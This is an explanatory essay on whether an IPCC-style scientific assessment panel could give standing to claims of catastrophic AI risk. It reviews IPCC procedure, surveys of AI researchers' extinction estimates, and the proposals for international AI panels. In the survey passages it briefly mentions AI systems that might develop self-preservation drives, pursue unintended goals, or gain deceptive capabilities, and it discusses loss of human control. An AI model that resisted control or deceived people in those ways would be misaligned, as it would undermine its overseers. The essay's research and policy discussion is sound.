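# Scientific assessment panels and the credibility of AI risk claims

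## What a scientific assessment body is and why AI risk claims lack settled standing

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, while others think this very unlikely. Much of the argument is about loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, though many also worry about people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks. In May 2023 many of the field's best-known scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

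Eminent computer scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it effectively zero. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun, have both argued that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. A minister or a newspaper reader has no good way to judge the arguments directly, and the experts' reputations are not much help either. They must therefore look for an institution that can say which views are serious. Climate science has such an institution, and people who discuss AI policy often ask whether AI could have one too.

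They would be asking it for standing. A claim has standing when governments, the press and the public treat it as a serious position held by competent people, whether or not they accept it as true.

### What counts as an assessment body

An assessment body is a group of experts with an official mandate to review existing research and report what it supports, without doing new research. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, describe such bodies as serving policymakers without telling them what policy to adopt. Their model case is the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation, which the General Assembly set up in 1955. Its experts evaluate sources of radiation and the harm they do, but leave safety standards to the International Atomic Energy Agency and others, which draw on the committee's findings. Velasco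 and colleagues credit this separation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. The committee's survival for seventy years is some evidence for their view, although radiation is a much narrower subject than AI, and the committee's mandate excludes economic effects and policy options.

Members of a scientific assessment body must review the literature, including the parts they dislike, and put their names to a common account of it. Several other sources of expert opinion or authority can be mistaken for such a body. A research institute produces new findings on questions it chooses and doesn't have to cover its rivals' work. A regulator makes rules and can enforce them. People who sign an open letter already agree with it and don't have to address the evidence against their position. An opinion survey records what researchers believe, but respondents usually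 don't have to give their reasons or answer one another.

Three such efforts matter most for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model. Scientists write its reports and governments approve the summaries. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of general-purpose AI chaired by Bengio, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its latest edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026.

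### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

An official mandate does not guarantee that anyone will listen. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied how science informs decisions on water, farming, fisheries and climate forecasts. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, they concluded that the intended users of information must see it as credible, legitimate and salient. Information is credible if they think it is scientifically sound, and legitimate if they think the process was fair, included the right people and considered their own concerns. It is salient if it bears on a decision they face, at the time they face it.

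All three are judgements that an audience makes, and audiences differ. Cash and colleagues illustrate this with the aquifer under the American Great Plains. State officials may trust an assessment by the state geological survey because it employs the best geologists and sends its work out for peer review, while landowners distrust the same document because its makers do not know the local ground. Few people in either group could check the hydrology. Cash and colleagues observe that people in this position judge credibility by how the scientists worked, who took part, and whether the organisation has been right before. A new AI body has no record, so its credibility depends more on its procedure and who takes part. Such a body also works in the conditions where Cash and colleagues found credibility hardest to establish, because opponents of an assessment's implications will play up any uncertainty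 and disagreement it contains.

A serious shortage of any one quality can make an assessment fail. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions they were not asking. In the early IPCC, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives. Their complaint was about legitimacy, and it would have stood even if every sentence in the reports had been correct. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later article by the same team, therefore recommends building up all three qualities together.

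Giving governments more control over a scientific assessment can make them more willing to accept it but make its findings less credible. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), published before the UN had settled the panel's design, recommended that independent experts write the annual report and a council of 40 member states approve it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council could change the wording. Governments with that much say would be more likely to regard the report as fair and to use it. But someone reading a hedged sentence about loss of control would have to wonder whether the hedge came from the evidence or from a vote.

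The proposal by Morse and colleagues contains a second tradeoff of this kind. To protect credibility, it bars people with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. But Morse and colleagues also thought that industry professionals have unmatched information about what AI systems can do, so they included some through an advisory council and up to three places on each working group. Such tradeoffs are not inevitable. Cash and colleagues give cases where the qualities rise together, such as when bringing in scientists from poorer countries makes an assessment both fairer and better informed.

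### How far AI researchers disagree

If AI researchers agreed about catastrophic risk, a minister could ask a few of them instead of convening a panel. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers they knew of. They contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 responded. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, puts the response rate at 15%.

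Grace and colleagues gave different wordings of the extinction question to different random groups. One group of 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, but they did not agree that the risk was small, since 47% put the probability above 10%. Another group answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, and 51% of them put the probability above 10%. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so consistent answers to the narrower question should have been no higher. The gap is small and may be chance, but it suggests that the figures should be treated as rough expressions of worry. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents know AI research but may lack skill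 at forecasting.

About two-thirds of respondents (68%) to the survey by Grace and colleagues thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Yet 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. As a group, AI researchers give extinction odds that most people would find alarming but also think that much of the concern about AI is misinformed, so they have not settled what standing the concern deserves.

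These figures are three years old, a long time in AI. AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a 2024 round whose results were still to come. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the same question and still used the 2023 numbers for human comparison.

Newer surveys are smaller or draw on a different population. Field wrote to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. He found two clusters of belief. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and can be switched off if they misbehave. People in the other see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop drives such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about the safety literature. Across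 the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. It may, but scepticism could as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people seldom read about worries they find far-fetched. The safety researchers, about a tenth of the sample, came mostly from a single fellowship programme.

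*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in rounds and may revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk in their field of knowledge, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Assuming governments and companies did nothing new, the experts on average gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%, falling to 12% if governments and companies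 took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

The 21.5% and the 5% from 2023 answer different questions, so they don't show that alarm has quadrupled. Saeri and colleagues could count a single very expensive cyberattack as a catastrophe, while the earlier question was about the end of humanity or of human control. They also recruited people who work on AI risk, and they warn that those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers. This kind of selection can outweigh other factors. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to an adapted version of the 2023 question from the audience of a public event at Harvard. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.

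After three rounds of the Delphi study, the experts had read one another's reasons but still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which may be the study's more telling result. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and dangerous capabilities, where there is no historical record to base an estimate on. A panel might get further, because experts who have to write a common text argue at much greater length than people filling in an online form, but it is unlikely to agree on a single probability soon.

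### Truth, seriousness and urgency

People who want a panel to pronounce on AI catastrophe may be hoping for any of three statements: that the catastrophe will or will not happen, that the claim is serious because competent people hold it on evidence they have stated, or that governments should act now. Standing means seriousness, so a claim can have standing while its truth and the need for immediate action remain open questions.

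AI researchers already separate these statements in surveys. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. A person can think a danger is exaggerated and still think it deserves professional concern. Researchers also distinguish between how serious a problem is and how urgent it is. Grace and colleagues summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". More than half of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

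Researchers' views on urgency may be changing. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, meaning work on the most advanced models. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster. The two surveys used different questions and different respondents, so comparing them does not measure a shift. A preference about pace is also poor evidence of how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 2% may want to stop because the loss would be total, while one who puts it at 20% may want to continue for the benefits or for fear of a rival.

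Nobody can yet establish whether claims about unbuilt AI systems are true. Whether the risks are urgent depends on how much risk a society will bear and what it would give up to reduce it, which no literature review can settle. Saeri and colleagues, having found probabilities above 10%, note that such a figure would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks and call for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay". Researchers are free to make that judgement, but an assessment body of the kind Velasco and colleagues describe would report the probabilities and the disagreement behind them, and leave governments to decide what is tolerable.

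A claim needs more than a competent supporter to count as serious, since with enough searching one can find such a person for almost any view. The claim must also be held "on stated evidence". To grant it standing in this sense, a panel has to set out what the evidence is, how strong it is, and why other competent people read it differently. This test applies to both LeCun's near-zero estimate and Yampolskiy's 99%.

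## How the IPCC turns research into an agreed statement

The IPCC has spent more than thirty years working out how hundreds of experts can jointly state what the evidence supports, how strong that evidence is and where they disagree. Its 195 member governments decide what it will report on, and their delegates agree on the wording of each summary, sentence by sentence, with the unpaid scientists who wrote it. The first of the IPCC's three working groups covers the physical science of climate change, and its August 2021 volume shows who can change the text at each step.

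### From outline to approved summary

According to the IPCC's timeline, work on the volume began in May 2017, when experts met in Addis Ababa to draft an outline. Member governments approved it that September. The outline contained little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but delegates argue over wording even at this stage. Kari De Pryck, who observed IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in outlines, because oil producers wanted to turn attention away from the main causes of warming.

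Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments nominate authors, but the bureau, the experts whom governments elect to lead the work, chooses them. The bureau picks from lists that governments and observer organisations supply, and it may add people whom nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views and regions, and for a mix of new and experienced authors. A government therefore can't easily keep its critics out of the report by leaving them off its own list. By the IPCC's count, the team chosen in January 2018 had 234 people from 64 countries, 63% of them new to the process.

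The authors then control the text for three years. According to IPCC figures, experts sent 23,462 comments on the first draft in 2019, and experts and governments sent 51,387 on the second in 2020, but none of them could order a change. Each chapter has its own review editors, who do not write it. They check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that the text reflects real controversies (InterAcademy Partnership, 2025). The procedures also require authors to identify rival views with significant scientific support and the arguments for them. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can look up which objections the authors rejected and why.

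Governments have real power only at the end, and only over the summary. About 300 delegates met online from 26 July to 6 August 2021 to go through it line by line. In De Pryck's account of how such sessions work, the authors sit on a podium while delegates propose changes to a text on a screen. If a few delegates remain unhappy with a sentence, they form a "huddle" with the authors in a corner or corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, led jointly by a delegate from a rich country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the dissenters can have their view recorded in a footnote or in the minutes, or everyone can agree to delete the sentence. In practice, delegates cannot impose wording that the authors reject, because the scandal would damage the whole organisation, but the authors come under heavy pressure to compromise.

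Delegates accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them, and the authors remain responsible for their contents. After the session, however, the authors may alter the chapters to make them consistent with the summary, which looks odd from outside. One of the edits listed for the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) changed "about 10 years earlier than the midpoint" to "in the early part" in a comparison with an earlier report, a small loss of precision. The chapters are protected against larger changes because the summary must itself agree with their findings, and the authors are at the session to say when it doesn't.

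### Words with numbers attached

Delegates argue over single words partly because some of those words have fixed meanings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the system, which IPCC authors call calibrated language. A team of authors first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then it rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses these two ratings to judge its confidence in the finding, on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high".

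Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but no formula sets the level. Two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same combination of evidence and agreement. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to report those two ratings without a confidence level. The same applies to any process that scientists understand poorly or cannot measure. The 2021 summary, for example, reports "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to the loss of ice from Antarctica, and gives no confidence level.

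The IPCC expresses probability on a separate scale from confidence. Authors may use the probability scale when they can put numbers on an outcome and already have high confidence in the underlying finding.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
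| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an author who calls something "likely" has not ruled out that it is nearly certain. "About as likely as not" is a claim about the odds, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to mean that they don't know. Members of the public often read these words quite differently from how the authors meant them. If the evidence is overwhelming, authors may drop the qualifiers and state the finding as fact.

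Much of the note is about how groups of experts go wrong. They tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and they cling to the numbers in the previous report. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also want authors to report on unlikely outcomes that would cause very large or irreversible damage. If one finding depends on another, authors should rate each separately, so that readers don't mistake confidence about what would follow from an event for confidence that the event will happen. Anyone assessing claims about AI catastrophe would need all three pieces of advice.

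### How one finding got its rating

The wording of the best-known rating in the 2013 report required a lot of judgement. Bindoff, Stott and colleagues (2013), in *Detection and Attribution of Climate Change*, rated it "extremely likely" that human activities had caused more than half of the rise in average surface temperature between 1951 and 2010.

The planet warmed by about 0.6°C over that period. To find out why, researchers run climate models with one influence at a time: greenhouse gases, other human influences such as aerosols (fine particles, which mostly cool the planet), or natural influences such as the sun and volcanoes. Each influence produces a different pattern of temperature change across the globe and over time. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much of each pattern is needed to reproduce the measured temperatures.

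The estimate of warming from greenhouse gases alone was wide, from 0.5°C to 1.3°C, because greenhouse gases and aerosols leave rather similar patterns. This makes it hard to distinguish strong greenhouse warming offset by strong aerosol cooling from smaller amounts of both. Their combined effect is much easier to estimate. Bindoff and colleagues put the total human contribution at 0.6°C to 0.8°C, and natural influences and the climate's own variability each within 0.1°C of zero. Half of the observed warming is 0.3°C, far below the bottom of the range for the human contribution.

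They also considered rival explanations. The sun's output had declined slightly over the last few decades of the period. Natural variability could account for the warming only if the models understated it by a factor of at least three, and comparison with observations gave no sign of that. They reported that with certain individual models the regression failed to find a greenhouse effect at all. They relied on averages over many models, which gave steadier results.

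The rating came last and was not calculated. In *The IPCC AR5 attribution statement*, Gavin Schmidt (2013) worked out that, if the published ranges were taken at face value, the chance that people had caused less than half of the warming was below 0.02%. The IPCC's wording allowed for a chance of up to 5%, about 250 times as much. Schmidt explains the gap as an allowance for structural uncertainty, meaning flaws in the methods, models or data that the error bars don't capture. The allowance seems sensible, but nobody can derive its size. The chapter does, however, lay out each step of the reasoning, so a sceptic can say which step is weak.

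### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

That finding was the fifth in a series. According to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, the first report, in 1990, had little observational evidence that people were affecting the climate. The 1995 report concluded that "the balance of evidence" suggested a "discernible" human influence. By then, researchers had begun to compare the geographical pattern of warming with the pattern that models predicted from greenhouse gases and aerosols together. Critics objected that the case rested mainly on surface temperatures, and that a real human effect should be visible elsewhere too. An opinion article in The Hill that defends the 1995 finding accepts that this criticism was valid.

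By 2001, researchers had used several models to look for human influence in the free atmosphere as well as at the surface. In simulations, natural influences alone could explain the warming of the early twentieth century but not the warming of the century's second half. Even when researchers doubled the models' estimates of natural variability, they could usually still detect the human effect. The IPCC wrote that year that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the past 50 years. In 2007, with many more simulations and a wider range of climate variables, it raised this to "very likely".

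The next step, to "extremely likely" in 2013, reflected both better evidence and a change in the claim. The authors had eleven more years of data and newer models, and they made better use of spatial patterns. But the 2007 statement was about greenhouse gases, while the 2013 statement was about all human influences together, which the regressions could measure more precisely. For greenhouse gases alone, Bindoff and colleagues left the rating at "very likely", so a reader who compared only the two ratings would overestimate how much the science had advanced.

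The 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) states: "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." This is more certain than the 2013 sentence but claims less, because it doesn't say how much of the warming people caused. A few lines later, the summary gives that amount as a "likely" range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C since the late nineteenth century, with a best estimate of 1.07°C, which is close to all the warming observed.

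The draft that the delegates received did not contain "unequivocal" either. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021), a record of the approval session by a service that covers UN environmental talks, describes how it was added. The scientists had written that human influence "has warmed the climate system". Luxembourg proposed "unequivocally" to make the sentence stronger. France, the UK, Jamaica and others agreed, while Saudi Arabia, China and India objected. The scientists then offered their own wording. India argued that confidence was not equally high for the air, the sea and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, answered that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the scientists backed her. Saudi Arabia eventually accepted the sentence with a small edit.

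Government delegates added the report's most famous word. The authors' draft already stated human influence as a fact, without any qualifier, so the delegates changed only the emphasis. The authors could have refused the change.

### What governments add, and what they cost

The procedure exists largely to win the consent of governments such as Saudi Arabia's. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck notes that governments are generally expected not to dispute approved sentences when they negotiate climate treaties. Velasco and colleagues credit line-by-line approval with securing political buy-in, and describe IPCC assessments as the scientific foundation of the Paris Agreement. The approved summary shows a sceptical minister what 234 scientists thought, as a statement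 from them alone would have, but also that governments with strong reasons to reject it could not find good enough grounds to do so.

Approving a report makes it more embarrassing for a state to disown the science later, but doesn't prevent it. In 2018, after delegates approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had a statement added to the minutes saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate talks that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a motion to "welcome" the report.

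The process is also slow. The 2021 volume took four years and three months from the outline meeting to approval. On that timetable, an AI report published in December 2026 would follow an outline drafted before ChatGPT existed. Line-by-line approval takes only two weeks of this time, and writing and review take most of the rest. The workload is growing too. The *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) reports that climate publications grew by more than 500% between the 2007 and 2021 assessments, and review comments by more than 260%.

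The other drawback is that politics affects the wording of summaries. John Houghton, a former leader of the IPCC's scientific work, maintained that no summary had ever been changed for political reasons, but De Pryck and other social scientists disagree, and the record supports them. In 2014, delegates fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments wanted both left out of the summary because they bore on the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some of the authors complained afterwards that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. The philosopher John Broome, an author that year, saw delegates nearly delete a paragraph on climate justice. They became more cooperative when the authors threatened to resign.

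Hannah Hughes recounts in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that in 1995, when outside groups could still speak during IPCC approval sessions, observers saw an American industry group working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to delay the meeting. The IPCC then restricted outside groups' participation in the sessions.

De Pryck finds that most government comments make the text clearer. The damage seems to be concentrated in sentences that touch a country's negotiating position. It is hard to measure there because authors who can guess a government's "red line" may soften a sentence before anyone asks. A reader's best remedy is to look at the chapters, which delegates do not edit. Several researchers have urged the IPCC to give the chapters more prominence for this reason.

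### The glacier error and the emails

The most damaging mistake in the IPCC's history was in a chapter, which delegates do not go through line by line. In the 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, the authors wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a scientist's remarks in a magazine. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left it in. The IPCC expressed regret in January 2010.

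The IPCC's written procedures covered everything that went wrong in this case. They provided for reviewers, review editors and a scale of probability words, but these safeguards depended on overworked people using them. Here the scale made an unsupported assertion look like a measurement.

The timing made it worse, because two months earlier someone had published more than a thousand emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, where several scientists had written for the IPCC. In one, the unit's director wrote of keeping two papers he thought poor out of the next report, which in the end cited both. British inquiries cleared the scientists of dishonesty but criticised them for being unwilling to share data. The emails did not alter the evidence for warming, which also came from many other groups, but they showed the public how much power authors have during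 the years they control the text.

The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to examine its procedures. The council published its review on 31 August 2010, as Hicks and Ward recount in *IPCC report writing process*. Reforms followed within months, including a protocol for correcting errors, guidance on using sources that had not been peer reviewed, clearer duties for review editors and work on a conflict-of-interest policy. The guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues also took up several of the council's recommendations. In 2011 the IPCC added an executive committee to act between full meetings, which Hughes describes as a way to deal with problems as they arose. Governments kept line-by-line approval throughout these changes.

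Surveys by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell between 2008 and 2010, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Most Americans still trusted scientists more than other sources on the subject. A recession and a bitter fight in Congress over climate legislation fell in the same period, so the decline can't be blamed entirely on the emails and the glacier error. It is even harder to tell whether the reforms restored any trust, since few people outside the field would have heard of an error protocol. The reforms more likely made the next mistake easier to correct in public.

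### Did the IPCC create the consensus?

Judging by the history of the attribution statement, the IPCC mostly did not make climate scientists agree, though people who hope a panel could settle the argument about AI sometimes speak as if it had. At each step, the IPCC's authors strengthened their wording after other researchers had published new evidence, and in 2013 they expressed much less confidence in their main finding than the published numbers implied. Many critics have accused the IPCC of being too cautious. The basic physics was also older than the panel. In 1979, nine years before governments founded the IPCC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by roughly 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

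The IPCC influences the research it assesses, so "certified" is not quite the right word either. Governments at the 2015 climate talks invited it to report on 1.5°C of warming, and Hughes points out that negotiations regularly produce concepts the IPCC has to evaluate and so helps to legitimise. Authors in the 2023 survey wanted the next report timed to fit the next round of coordinated climate modelling, and a shared schedule would mean that neither the assessment nor the research was wholly independent of the other.

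The IPCC did create agreement among governments, and it did so early. Hughes notes that its 1990 report gave states the common scientific understanding from which they began to negotiate a climate convention. They concluded the convention in 1992, before anyone had firmly detected the human contribution to climate change. IPCC authors did not commit themselves even to a "discernible" human influence until 1995.

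This is encouraging for people who want an AI panel, because it means a risk can be taken seriously before the harm shows up in the data. But in 1990 the IPCC could say it was certain that emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the surface. Its scientists agreed on the mechanism and disagreed about the size and timing of the warming. AI researchers disagree about the mechanism itself. The two groups in Field's survey differed even on whether future systems would have goals of their own. Under Mastrandrea and colleagues' rules, a team facing such a split would probably have to report limited evidence and low agreement about loss of control, give no confidence level, and explain what the answer depends on.

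## Proposals for an IPCC-style body on AI

In 2018, Canada and France proposed an AI body modelled on the IPCC, and technology executives, academics and UN advisers have since made at least half a dozen similar proposals. The IPCC is the obvious template. Hughes notes that it shaped the global panel on biodiversity and that negotiators looked to it when planning another on chemicals and waste. But a few proponents of an AI body seem to have wanted mainly to use the IPCC's name, and others disagreed about whether to copy the role of governments, which approve its summaries, or that of scientists, who write its reports.

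### The French-Canadian panel

In June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. They hoped it would become a "global point of reference" for sharing research results and good practice, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). By December it was called the International Panel on AI and had a draft mandate from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. Scientists, companies, civil society and governments would all take part, and the panel would write reports when its members asked for them. The suggested themes included privacy, trust, the future of work and human rights, but not catastrophe. The founders had already decided that countries should adopt AI, since the panel's mission was to support and guide its "responsible adoption".

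The United States refused to join. WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported just over a year later that the other six G7 members had signed up and that the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. American officials feared that it would concentrate on regulation and hamper innovation. The United States joined in May 2020, apparently because staying out would have given China more influence. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reports that the White House's chief technology officer said American officials had worked hard to make clear that the partnership would not set standards or make policy.

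An assessment body would have met that condition, since the IPCC doesn't set standards either. But the partnership that began work in June 2020 was not an assessment body. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* describes experts from companies, universities and non-profits carrying out research and pilot projects under a council that included government ministers. Bengio co-chaired the group on responsible AI. The members' aim to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" was reasonable, but pursuing it does not produce an agreed statement of what the evidence supports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, later absorbed the partnership.

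### The proposals of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, attention moved to the most advanced systems. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) outlined four bodies that governments might create. One was an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. The team, which included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, argued that some dangers might call for international action before any harm occurred, and that experts did not broadly agree even on where AI development might lead.

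Ho and colleagues acknowledged that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, whereas the IPCC's 2021 volume drew on 14,000 papers. The commission they proposed might therefore have to organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework before it had much to assess. If governments nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline to protect the work from politics. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a consensus and suggested that quicker, less formal panels might be needed.

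On 19 October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, published *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* in the Financial Times. The article proposed an International Panel on AI Safety that would report which models existed, what they could do and how they might develop over the next three years. Computer scientists and researchers would run it, without diplomats or political appointees.

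Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) set out design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The seven signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. They restricted the panel to safety and security, left other subjects to other forums and gave it no power to regulate. They left funding, governance and international support for further discussion, though these are most of what the designer of such a body has to decide. The proposers did not say in either text who would appoint the members, and they gave governments no part in approving the findings, although the IPCC, which they took as their model, uses that procedure to secure governments' consent.

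Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said more about the purpose of such a body and less about its design. In an interview that month, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, he said the world should treat the risk from AI as seriously as climate change. He said governments had responded too slowly to warming and could not risk the same delay with AI. He wanted to start with something like the IPCC and later add equivalents of CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis was openly asking for catastrophic risk to be taken seriously, whereas Suleyman and his co-signatories wrote only of safety and security risks and did not mention extinction.

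### The argument for two bodies

By mid-2024 the International AI Safety Report had an interim edition, and UN negotiators were discussing a separate scientific panel. That July, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI governance centre held a workshop on how the two might fit together. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on the workshop and concluded that no single organisation could do all the assessment work.

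Part of their reasoning is that a report limited to the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology, including poorer states, China and France. Ireland's representative had already complained that the tone of the interim edition was "excessively negative". But a broader report meant to please everyone would take longer and give its authors more to quarrel over, and Britain and the United States might suspect the other countries of diluting the discussion of risk.

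Official scientific assessments usually rest on peer-reviewed papers and government data, but AI researchers publish much of their important work without peer review, and companies keep many of the newest results to themselves. To use such material, authors have to vet each source and deal with firms that have reasons to slant what they share. Pouget and colleagues thought this might take a sizeable group of very good scientists who are free to use their own judgement.

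That freedom makes it harder to win governments' consent. Officials accept findings more readily when they have helped to write them, but their involvement slows the work and may weaken it. Pouget and colleagues thought this danger was greatest where uncertainty is greatest, as when authors put probabilities on future scenarios. Any assessment of loss of control would depend on such passages.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed splitting the work. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and officials would spend several years writing a report together on AI's benefits as well as its risks. Negotiating the report would be valuable in itself, because the same people would meet again in other AI talks. The group also considered the lighter procedure of the UN radiation committee, where governments comment on drafts without approving them, but decided it would suit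 AI less well, partly because radiation science is much more stable.

A separate organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics from around the world would control the text, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Without government delegates involved, the academics could attempt forecasts and scenarios. Britain had already set up a broadly similar arrangement for the International AI Safety Report, but the proposed organisation would involve more countries and be permanent.

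Pouget and colleagues considered several possible hosts for the body, each with drawbacks, and did not choose one. The new AI safety institutes, which several governments had founded to study advanced systems, had the technical knowledge, but there were only about ten of them and none in China. The OECD was used to producing yearly expert reports, but China is not a member and the organisation generally acts by consensus. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was the most independent candidate, but it raised its money project by project and might have had little leverage over companies.

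They wanted the two reports to be loosely linked. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input to its own, and the two groups could share advisers. If either had to wait for the other or match its conclusions, each would lose what it was good at. They cited the 2006 Stern Review as a precedent, a British government study of the economics of climate change that influenced UN work through its quality.

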